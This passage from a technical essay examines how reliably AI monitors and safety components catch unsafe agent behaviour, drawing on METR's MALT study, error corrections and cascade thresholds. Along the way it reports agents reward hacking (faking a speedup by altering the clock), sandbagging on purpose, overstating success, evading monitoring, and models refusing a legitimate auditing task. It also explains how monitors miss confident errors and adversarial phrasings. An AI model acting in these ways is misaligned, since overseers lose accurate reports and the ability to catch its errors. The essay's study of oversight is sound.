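METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, built such a collection, called MALT. It holds 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed concerning behaviour. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign but expects about 6% of those labels (nearly 500) to be wrong, so it tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

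The monitors were general language models instructed to score each transcript from 0 to 10. METR compared them at a 5% false-alarm rate because it estimated that its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance or sabotage.

The two figures rest on very different evidence. The reward hacking occurred naturally, but there were only 103 examples. METR had found them through anomalous scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, followed by manual review. A hack that produced an ordinary score and used none of the keywords would probably not be in the collection, so the monitors may do worse on real traffic than on MALT. This is the same problem as with the allowed calls, but now it affects the measurement of the monitors. METR's monitors also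 failed to flag a few obvious hacks that METR found by other means. In one transcript, an agent asked to speed up a program instead altered the clock, making the program appear to run a thousand times faster. The monitor gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and praised the agent's "valid algorithmic optimizations".

METR produced most of the sandbagging examples by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back, then having another model edit the reasoning so that it no longer mentioned the instruction. For example, "since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became a statement that the agent wanted to. METR acknowledges that the resulting sandbagging is often obvious, and monitors did noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging when they couldn't read the reasoning. An agent that sandbagged on its own initiative might act like a weaker model and write nothing incriminating,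 so the 78% is a poor guide to how many such agents a monitor would catch.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran these tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the instructions close to the originals so that the results would be comparable. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The reward-hacking result had improved over the year, but the sandbagging result had barely changed. One possible reason is that some sandbagging leaves too little trace in a transcript for any reader to find, in which case better models won't help much.

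Hall and Thompson also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, and both refused the auditing task. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have avoided the refusals. Still, a supervisor needs a rule for handling them. If the supervisor leaves refusals out of the count, the auditor's error rates cover only the transcripts it audited, which may well exclude the most alarming ones. It would be safer to treat each refused transcript as unaudited and pass it to another auditor.

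Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, got much worse results with a different design. Their benchmark has 1,505 pairs, each with one misbehaving and one benign response to the same kind of task. The labels come from how they built the pairs. For sycophancy, for example, they took a question that a model answered correctly, added a hint such as "I'm certain that the answer is D", and kept the case only if the model switched to the wrong answer. For specification gaming, which includes reward hacking, two experts had to agree that the response exploited a loophole.

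They tested 22 models, mostly cheap ones, in two ways. The model either gave only a verdict or also had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported. These are the overall results for four of them:

| Model | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
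| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses in all four models, but in three of them it also produced many more false alarms. Across all 22 models, fewer misses tended to come with more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The false-alarm rates of 32% to 58% are far above the 5% in the MALT tests, but I would not read that gap as a measure of progress. The models are older and weaker than the ones Hall and Thompson used, nobody tuned their thresholds, and many of the benign responses come from tasks that tempt the agent to cheat, which makes them look more suspicious than ordinary work.

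In the same study, Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. Training on every category still left the specification gaming rate at 70%. An auditor's error rate on one kind of misbehaviour can therefore be a poor predictor of its error rate on another, and a supervisor that measures only the familiar kinds may badly misjudge the auditor's errors on the rest.

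### Eighty catches among 49,531 flags

Suppose the supervisor in the invented example is about as good as the best auditors were on sandbagging. It catches 80% of unsafe calls and flags 5% of safe ones. If it rereads every allowed call, the month looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe calls | 49,451 | 939,559 | 989,010 |
| All allowed calls | 49,531 | 939,579 | 989,110 |

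Only about one flag in 619 is correct. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula, in which $\pi$ is the true rate. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe calls that the auditor flags, here 80%, and specificity is the share of safe calls that it leaves alone, here 95%:

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

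With $\pi$ this small, even perfect sensitivity would only raise the number of catches from 80 to 100 and hardly change the share.

The figure of 80 again assumes that the supervisor's errors are independent of the classifier's.

### Correcting the auditor's count

The supervisor flagged 5.008% of the allowed calls, while only 0.010% were unsafe. It can try to subtract its own mistakes from the flagged share. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such errors in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

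*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flags. Let $p$ be the observed rate of flags. Some flags are unsafe calls that the auditor caught, and the others are safe calls that it flagged by mistake:

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)$$

Collecting the terms with $\pi$ gives

$$p = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,\pi + (1 - \text{specificity}),$$

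and solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the example this is (0.050076 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which comes to 0.0101%, or 100 misses. The correction recovers the right answer exactly, provided that the supervisor knows its own error rates exactly. Small mistakes about specificity have large effects:

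| Specificity the supervisor assumes | Estimated misses among the allowed calls |
|---|---|
| 94.9% | −1,220 |
| 95.0% (correct) | 100 |
| 95.1% | 1,417 |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity shifts the estimate by about 13 times the true rate. To measure specificity even that precisely, with 95% confidence, somebody would have to correctly label about 180,000 safe calls. Knowing the specificity exactly wouldn't be enough either, because the number of false flags would typically vary by a couple of hundred from month to month by chance alone, and there are only 80 real catches to detect.

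These problems are familiar from medicine. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about Covid-19 surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) complain that the correction often gives negative rates and treats the test's accuracy as certain. Both problems have also appeared in work on AI judges. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the correction also breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1. The auditor then flags safe and unsafe cases about equally often, so its flags carry little or no information.

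A supervisor can at least include the uncertainty in the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for an AI classifier that compared 65,704 pairs of review comments. In a labelled set, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis redrew these rates at random 10,000 times and repeated the correction each time. This accounts for the error due to a small labelled set, but it still assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on all the pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs of two human reviews, so the study had to assume that the same error rates applied to them.

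In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction changed the difference between two test conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The difference was 7.0 points according to the study's main rater, also a language model, so the corrected figure was about as far from the rater's as the uncorrected one. With 48 labelled cases per condition, the interval for the corrected difference included zero.

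The correction measures sensitivity on unsafe cases and specificity on safe ones, so the labelled set doesn't need a realistic mixture of the two. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the share of positives in the labelled set, and the correction stayed almost unbiased. A method that calibrates the judge's graded scores instead was off by up to 14 percentage points, although its intervals were about nine times narrower when the mixture was realistic. A supervisor can therefore measure an auditor's sensitivity on planted unsafe calls without waiting for 100 real ones, as long as the planted calls are as hard to detect as real ones.

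### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference takes a different route to the true rate and doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a small random sample, and the AI auditor labels both that sample and a much larger set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a refined version as

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{test}} - \hat{p}_{\text{cal}}).$$

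Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the small sample that people found unsafe, $\hat{p}_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the same sample that the auditor flagged, and $\hat{p}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the large set that it flagged. Suppose people find a minor fault in 30% of 500 sessions, and the auditor flags 26% of those 500 but 28% of all sessions. The small sample appears to contain slightly too few suspicious sessions, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate rises to 32%. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate vary as little as possible. If the auditor's labels are worthless, $\lambda$ should be close to zero, so that the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

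This helps more when the auditor's labels correlate closely with the human ones. For a fault that occurs in 30% of sessions, an auditor with 80% sensitivity and 5% false alarms would make each human label as informative as about two and a half labels without the auditor. For the allowed calls in the invented example, the same auditor would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 0.1%. Nearly all of its flags there would be false alarms, so they would hardly correlate with the human labels, and the supervisor would be back to relying on a random audit that usually finds nothing.

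The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that the small sample comes from the same population as the large set. The second assumption makes the labels hard to reuse. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, they apply only to the model whose outputs people labelled, so a developer who replaces the agent needs new ones. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the developer can in principle keep the labelled set when the agent changes, but only if the auditor has the same error rates on the new agent's work.

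### Which measurements are within reach

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are already extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not when it is very important to catch nearly every case. The calculations above support this only if the behaviour isn't too rare.

A rate of about 2% is near the limit of what an auditor like this can practically measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe cases of overstating success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. An auditor with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, checking those sessions for one of the two behaviours, would flag about 6.5% of them, more than three times the true rate. Correcting for the auditor's error rates would bring the estimate back to 2%. But if the false alarm rate came from about 1,000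 labelled benign sessions, roughly as many as METR reviewed, the estimate would be uncertain by about 1.8 points either way. With 13,000 labelled sessions, that source of error would shrink to half a point. If the true rate were 20%, 1,000 sessions would be enough.

When misses are as rare as one in 9,900 allowed calls, an AI auditor is more useful for choosing which calls people should read. A random sample of 3,000 calls contains nearly five misses on average if it is drawn from the calls the auditor flagged, compared with 0.3 if it is drawn from all allowed calls. This is risk-weighted sampling with the auditor's flag as the risk signal, so the supervisor still needs to sample some unflagged calls, and the earlier warning about unflagged calls applies here too.

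A stricter threshold might help more. Suppose the auditor caught only 30 of the 100 misses but flagged just one safe call in 10,000. It would raise about 129 flags, few enough for a person to check every one. If tests with planted cases had shown that the auditor catches 30% of misses, the reviewer could estimate from the 30 confirmed misses that there were about 100 in total. It is uncertain whether current auditors can reach a false-alarm rate that low. METR found significant room for improvement where people can accept only very few false alarms.

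A supervisor still isn't safe to rely on as the last check before serious harm. Even if people read all 49,531 flags in the example without error, 20 unsafe calls would remain among the 939,579 the supervisor cleared. Lowering its threshold could catch some of them, but Hall and Thompson had to sift through more false alarms the harder they tried to catch every real problem.

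## When should uncertainty trigger another check?

A further check takes time and money, so a supervisor has to decide which cases to check again. When a tool call is waiting for a verdict, the safety component estimates the probability $p$ that the call is unsafe, and the enforcement layer can allow it, block it or escalate it. The right choice depends on $p$, how bad each mistake would be, and how good the next checker is.

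### Comparing the costs

Chow (1957) studied this problem for machines that read characters. Such a machine could reject a case, meaning leave it undecided, which became known as the reject option. Chow gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The best rule for when to reject, which he described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is now called Chow's rule.

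For the tool call, suppose that the loss is 1,000 for allowing an unsafe call, 10 for blocking a safe one, 1 for running a further check and 0 for a correct decision. If $p$ is the probability that the call is unsafe, the expected loss is $1000p$ for allowing it and $10(1-p)$ for blocking it. If no check is available, the enforcement layer should allow the call when $p$ is below about 0.99% and block it otherwise.

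A perfect checker always leads to the right decision, so using it has an expected loss of 1 whatever $p$ is. Allowing the call has an expected loss of $1000p$, which exceeds 1 when $p$ is above 0.1%. Blocking the call has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$, which exceeds 1 when $p$ is below 90%. A perfect checker is therefore worth using for any $p$ between 0.1% and 90%.

Now replace it with a checker that misses 20% of unsafe calls and flags 5% of safe ones, like the auditor in the earlier example. If the enforcement layer follows its verdict, the expected cost is

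$$1 + 0.20 \times 1000\,p + 0.05 \times 10\,(1-p) = 1.5 + 199.5\,p.$$

This equals the cost of allowing at about 0.19% and the cost of blocking at about 4.1%. Outside that range, the enforcement layer should decide immediately.

| Decision | $p$ = 0.05% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Block | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Call the perfect checker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Call the imperfect checker | 1.6 | 3.5 | 21.5 |

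The usual textbook version of Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, centres the band on 50% because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier rejects every case between 20% and 80%. Here a miss is a hundred times as bad as a wrong block, so neither band is centred on 50%, and a check is most useful when $p$ is about 1%. A component that puts $p$ at 1% is 99% sure that the call is safe, which most people would call confident. An enforcement layer that escalates on prediction uncertainty alone, as the Flywheel's does with one of its two thresholds, could therefore escalate the wrong calls. If its uncertainty measure peaks at 50%, it will escalate calls that it should block and allow calls that it should escalate.

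The band also narrows as the checker gets worse, and this has little to do with the price of the check. Even if the imperfect check were free, it would be worth running only when the probability is between about 0.06% and 4.5%. At 10%, a verdict of "safe" from this checker lowers the probability to 2.3%, which is still above the 0.99% threshold for blocking, so the enforcement layer should block the call whatever the checker finds.

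Doctors face the same decision when they can treat a patient, leave the patient untreated or order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for this decision, and their formulas give the same 0.06% and 4.5% for a free test. The range between the thresholds depends on the stakes. One study the paper reviews asked doctors about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their answers implied that a test was useful when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97% for stable inpatients, and between 0.08% and 23% for unstable ones.

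People are not good at setting such thresholds by feel. According to calculations, doctors should treat a common form of tuberculosis once its probability reaches around 2–3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. De Rooij and colleagues explain that doctors may feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they fail to prevent. An operator who dreads complaints about blocked work might make a similar mistake and let calls through unless they look likely to be dangerous.

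### The rule applied to a month of calls

In the invented example, 900 of the blocked calls were unsafe, and 80 of the 100 misses were among the 20,000 allowed calls that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the imperfect checker has the same error rates on every group of calls and that its mistakes are independent of the classifier's.

| Group | Calls | Share unsafe | Effect of checking every call |
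|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, borderline | 20,000 | 0.4% | Saves about 34,000 |
| Allowed, other | 969,110 | 0.002% | Loses about 1,440,000 |
| Blocked | 10,890 | 8.3% | Loses about 96,000 |

On the borderline calls, the checker stops 64 more unsafe calls, which saves 64,000. The checks cost 20,000 and the 996 wrong blocks cost 9,960, so the net saving is 34,040. The other allowed calls include only 20 unsafe ones, so almost any check on them costs more than it saves.

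Although most blocked calls are harmless, letting a second model release the ones it thinks are safe would increase the total cost. It would release about 9,490 harmless calls but also 180 unsafe ones, which would cost more than leaving all those harmless calls blocked. A perfect reviewer would save about 89,000 on the same group. With costs like these, a supervisor of this quality should be allowed to stop borderline calls but not to release blocked ones.

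The borderline calls are probably harder than average, so the real saving would be smaller. The loss assigned to a check isn't fixed either, because each extra case takes up reviewers' limited time. The rule also depends on an accurate $p$. If the component reports 0.05% for a call whose true probability is 0.5%, the enforcement layer allows it at an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for a perfect check. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can correct for a component that is consistently overconfident in its "safe" verdicts, but not for one that is only occasionally overconfident.

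### Will the next checker do any better?

So far we have assumed that the checker has the same error rates on every call. In practice it may make few errors on code and many on payments, in which case the component's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether escalation helps.

Whether a component escalates a case should depend on how much more accurate the next checker is on that kind of case. Suppose the component is right about a certain kind of payment 60% of the time and the next checker is right 62% of the time. For a certain kind of shell command, the figures are 80% and 99%. If the component escalates the cases it is least confident about, it escalates the payments, where the next checker is barely more accurate, and decides the commands itself. Escalating the commands instead of the payments would lead to fewer mistakes.

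Learning to defer means training a rule that estimates this difference. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compared such rules with plain confidence thresholds in cascades, where each classifier either answers or passes the case to the next. The thresholds often worked well, even though they ignore the later models' errors. Learned rules did significantly better when the later models were specialists, when the labels were noisy, and when the test cases differed from the training cases. A supervisor is likely to meet all of these conditions. But training such a rule requires cases with verdicts from both checkers and a known right answer, and few such cases exist for unsafe calls.

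The harm a mistake would do also depends on the action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. With the same memory and the same confidence in it, the agent can send routine documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable.

They prove that as the loss from a mistake grows, the best decision can go from acting to checking and then to declining without a check. In the tool-call example, with $p$ held at 1% and an imperfect checker, the enforcement layer should allow the call if the loss from a miss is below about 187, have it checked up to about 4,200, and block it above that. For the most serious actions, then, passing a mediocre check is not enough reason to go ahead. With a perfect checker, there would be no upper limit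 on the losses for which checking is better than blocking.

Two checks can also be worth running when one isn't. At $p$ = 10%, a single "safe" verdict from the imperfect checker lowers the probability to 2.3%, and blocking still has the lower expected cost. A second "safe" verdict lowers it to 0.5% if the two verdicts' errors are independent, which is low enough to let the call run. This plan has an expected cost of about 6.8, compared with 9 for blocking at once. Wang and colleagues' system therefore looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile.

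They tested the policy in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. The policy spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy that had the same information. Neither policy approved a harmful action at the gate, but both had a rate of about 7% on a broader measure of harm. A policy that ran every available check cost more than either and still approved harmful actions, presumably because some checks gave wrong answers and some facts had no check.

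### Answering only above a threshold

Unlike the cost rule, selective classification does not need a probability for each case. The component gives a verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. The threshold only has to separate the cases the component usually gets right from the others. The share of cases on which it gives a verdict is its coverage.

Suppose a component judges 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong:

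| Verdicts given | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| The 800 most confident | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| The 500 most confident | 50% | 10 | 2% |

Raising the threshold lowers the error rate on the cases the component still decides, but it doesn't make the component more accurate. In the second row, the other 60 errors are among the 200 cases that now go to another person or model. If that reviewer is no better, the mistakes will still happen.

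The threshold also has to be set using a limited number of labelled cases, so the measured error rate is sometimes lower than the true one by luck. The obvious method, taking the lowest threshold with an acceptable measured error rate, tends to pick a threshold where this happened because it searches through many of them.

### A cascade with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee, and extends it to a cascade of judges. The judges are language models that compare two answers to the same request, or two summaries of the same text, and predict which one most people would prefer. The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.

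The procedure starts with a calibration set of 500 cases that people have already labelled. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each. For any confidence threshold, one can then count the judge's errors among the cases that scored above it.

The next step allows for luck. If $n$ cases lie above the threshold and the judge got $k$ of them wrong, the method computes the highest true error rate $R$ that is still compatible with so few errors:

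$$\hat{R}^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ cases when each has probability $R$ of being wrong, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With 12 errors in 200 cases and $\delta$ = 10%, the measured error rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 8.8%, which meets a limit of 10%. Twenty cases with no errors don't meet that limit, because their upper bound is 10.9%. The rule of three for clean audits uses the same logic.

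The bound holds for one threshold, but the user wants to try many. If each of 100 bad thresholds had a 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one might well pass. Jung and colleagues handle this with fixed-sequence testing. They start from the strictest threshold, loosen it step by step, stop at the first one that fails and keep the last one that passed. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$ however many thresholds there are.

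Jung and colleagues get the confidence scores from what they call simulated annotators. They show the judge five examples of one person's preferences, ask it to predict the verdict, and repeat this for five people. If the five predictions differ, the averaged confidence is low. With GPT-4 on a set of chatbot answers, this method cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement from 0.22 to 0.10. Examples with randomly assigned preferences already brought the gap down to 0.11, so most of the gain didn't come from imitating real people. On summaries, the real preferences made more of a difference.

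If the first judge isn't confident enough, the case passes to a stronger one. Each judge has its own confidence threshold, calibrated only on the cases that all earlier judges declined. With three judges, each is allotted a third of the 10% chance of failure. If every threshold keeps its judge's error rate within the limit, the cascade's error rate is also within the limit, because it is a weighted average of the judges' error rates. If the last judge also declines a case, somebody else has to decide it.

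Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on summaries, with a 90% target and 1,000 random splits into calibration and test cases:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges if its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold with a measured error rate below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
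| The cascade, with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

GPT-4 never met the target when it had to judge every case. The obvious way of choosing a threshold met it in less than half the runs. The cascade met it about as often as promised, and its coverage was only two percentage points lower than the threshold method's. The two weaker models gave more than half of the cascade's verdicts.

Those models are now old, so the coverage figures are weak evidence of what current models could do. The method still applies because it works with any judge and any confidence score, and a better judge or score increases the coverage.

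The cases on which the judges abstained were also harder for people. In a separate test on chatbot answers, people agreed with the majority 90% of the time on cases that the cascade judged and 82% of the time on those on which it abstained. So if the cascade escalates a case to only one human reviewer, another might well decide it differently.

### A promise about the average or about each run

Upper bounds are cautious, so they reduce coverage. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) criticise earlier methods for rejecting too many cases and propose a more permissive rule. For a 10% limit on the error rate, each correct verdict adds 0.1 to a total and each error subtracts 0.9. A threshold is acceptable if the total for the calibration cases above it is at least 1. With 100 such cases, this rule allows nine errors, while Jung and colleagues' bound, for a single judge and a 10% chance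 of failure, allows only five.

In tests with a 10% limit, SCOPE's error rate among accepted verdicts was 9.7–9.9%, so it was barely stricter than it needed to be. But it guarantees only that the error rate stays within the limit on average over many possible calibration sets. Because the average was so close to the limit, many individual runs must have exceeded it. That may be enough for someone comparing thousands of chatbots, but a hospital that calibrates its safety component once and then uses it for a year has more reason to want Jung and colleagues' guarantee, which holds for at least nine calibration sets out of ten.

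### When more confidence doesn't mean less risk

Jung and colleagues observed that the error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls. Two later groups, with two authors in common, found that this often isn't true.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, asked judges to pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 candidates instead of two. A judge's probabilities add up to 100%, so each candidate tends to get a smaller share when there are more of them. The favourite's score also no longer determines the runner-up's, as it does with two candidates. If the favourite of 20 has 30%, the runner-up might have 29% or 4%. Li and colleagues compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the judgments that passed the stricter one agreed less with people. This would never happen if confidence tracked risk perfectly, and would happen about half the time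 if the two were unrelated. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, it happened in 14% of pairs with 5 candidates and 34% with 20.

Li and colleagues' remedy has two stages. First they check where the judge ranked the human favourite in each calibration case. If the favourite was among the judge's top three in about 90% of cases, the shortlist for every new case is the judge's top three. Then the judge picks one candidate from the shortlist, but only if that candidate leads the runner-up by a large enough margin, which they set with the same upper bound and fixed sequence as before. If the shortlist contains the human favourite at least 90% of the time, and the judge's choices from those shortlists are right at least 90% of the time, the final agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

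Multiplying the two rates requires the extra assumption that a larger margin doesn't make the right candidate less likely to be on the shortlist. Li and colleagues tested this and found support for it in their data, but it isn't mathematically certain, so the full guarantee is weaker than the guarantee for the shortlist alone.

With 10 candidates, the two-stage method met the 81% target in more than 90% of runs for every judge and dataset in the main comparison. With the strongest judge, it gave a verdict on 64–72% of cases, compared with 50–58% for a one-stage method with the same score. The one-stage methods met the target in only 48–79% of runs.

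That last result is odd, because fixed-sequence testing shouldn't need confidence to track risk. *Learn then Test* (2021) shows that any order controls the chance of error if the user fixes it in advance. A good order only makes the test more likely to accept useful thresholds. If confidence tracks risk badly, the procedure should stop early and leave many cases undecided, but it shouldn't violate its error guarantee more often.

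Some of the one-stage figures also can't be right. Li and colleagues report that the smallest judge's agreement on a set of chatbot conversations averaged 74% over the runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and that it exceeded 81% in 47.6% of runs. With that average and spread, no more than about one run in seven could have exceeded 81%. Their evidence that confidence stops tracking risk is more convincing than their evidence about how often the older guarantee fails.

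A large number of candidates matters when a component has to choose among many categories of harm, or when a supervisor has to say which of 20 steps went wrong. Many safety components return only "safe" or "unsafe", but the problem can occur with two candidates as well. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested Jung and colleagues' method with two cascades of newer models on four datasets. With a target of 85%, the method succeeded in 37% to 91% of runs. Chance variation in the test cases could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not a rate of 37%.

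Jin and colleagues trained a small neural network to give higher confidence to the verdicts that people agreed with. This improved the success rate in all eight combinations of cascade and dataset, but only two reached 90%. Success rates were lowest, at 52% and 43%, on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness and is the dataset closest to a safety component's work. An operator who wants to rely on such a guarantee should therefore test the chosen threshold on their own fresh labelled cases.

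### What the guarantee leaves out

The mathematics relies on new cases coming from the same population as the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested a departure from this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although its coverage at the 85% target was 55%, compared with 63% in the ordinary test. This was a fairly mild change because the new chatbots were answering familiar kinds of question, whereas an agent that gains a new tool may produce calls unlike any in the calibration set.

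An attacker can cause far more errors than the guarantee allows, because the guarantee covers only typical cases and the attacker chooses which cases to send. Suppose one unusual phrasing makes the component confidently accept a dangerous command. That phrasing might never occur among the 500 ordinary cases used for calibration. The calibration would then be correct and the guarantee would hold for ordinary traffic, but the attacker could send that phrasing every time.

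Agreement is also a poor target when unsafe cases are rare. In the invented example, a component that allowed every call would easily pass a test for 90% agreement. A stricter limit needs far more labels. Even if all 500 calibration cases were accepted and none was unsafe, the upper bound on the unsafe share, at 90% confidence, would still be 0.46%. At the costs above, a perfect check is worth calling once the unsafe share reaches 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that the share is below 0.1%, somebody would have to label about 2,300 accepted cases and find none unsafe.

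Even such a result would be an average. If 1% of the accepted calls delete databases, 5% of those deletions are unsafe, and all other calls are harmless, the overall unsafe share is 0.05%. That is well under the limit, although each deletion is risky enough that the enforcement layer should block it. The operator can calibrate deletions separately, but only after someone has thought of them as a category. The operator can also run the same test on planted unsafe calls alone, which limits the miss rate directly if those calls are as hard to catch as real ones.

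Finally, the guarantee is about agreement with people, who can be wrong. Anthropic's paid testers approved about 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, so a component that allowed all of those commands would have met an 85% agreement target. More labels from the same testers wouldn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues warn against reading such guarantees as "absolute correctness certificates" and want people to keep overseeing high-stakes evaluations, but those people would have to judge more carefully than the testers did.

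## How often is a safety component confident and wrong?

A check triggered by uncertainty can't catch confident mistakes, because those cases never reach the next checker. In the invented example, 80 of the classifier's 100 misses were among the 20,000 borderline calls. The other 20 were among the 969,110 calls it scored as more clearly safe. To catch those by moving the threshold, the enforcement layer would have to escalate nearly everything.

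Even a perfectly calibrated component makes some confident errors. If it gives each of 1,000 calls a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, about one of them will be unsafe. The practical question is whether confident errors are as rare as the component's stated confidence implies.

### How well does confidence detect errors?

JEV is a commercial judge that chooses between labels and returns a probability for each, but no text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds a cascade around it that uses the highest label probability as JEV's confidence. If this is at least 90%, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 decides the case without seeing JEV's verdict. When the task is to compare two answers, JEV judges the pair in both orders and the cascade averages the probabilities.

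On 1,610 pairs not used to choose the threshold, the cascade escalated 31.5%, and the escalated pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. The cascade was right on 93.4% of all the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. JEV was confident in the other 15% of its errors, roughly 20, so these became the cascade's final verdicts.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates wrong verdicts from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two wrong verdicts have confidences of 60% and 95%, and three right ones have 70%, 90% and 99%, the wrong verdict has the lower confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A useless signal scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

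A safety component with a high AUROC can still make confident errors. In the invented example, the AUROC for misses among the allowed calls is about 0.89 if the order within each group is random, yet 20 of the 100 misses do not trigger a check.

JEV's confidence was less reliable on misleading pairs, in which the worse answer was written more elaborately. Its AUROC was 0.76 on these pairs, compared with 0.84 on pairs whose answers were written in the same style. A calibrated judge is wrong 5–10% of the time when its confidence is between 90% and 95%. In that range, JEV was wrong on 7 of 136 same-style pairs (5%) and 26 of 151 misleading pairs (17%). With a threshold of 99%, the cascade would have matched GPT-6 on the misleading pairs, but it would have escalated 76% of them.

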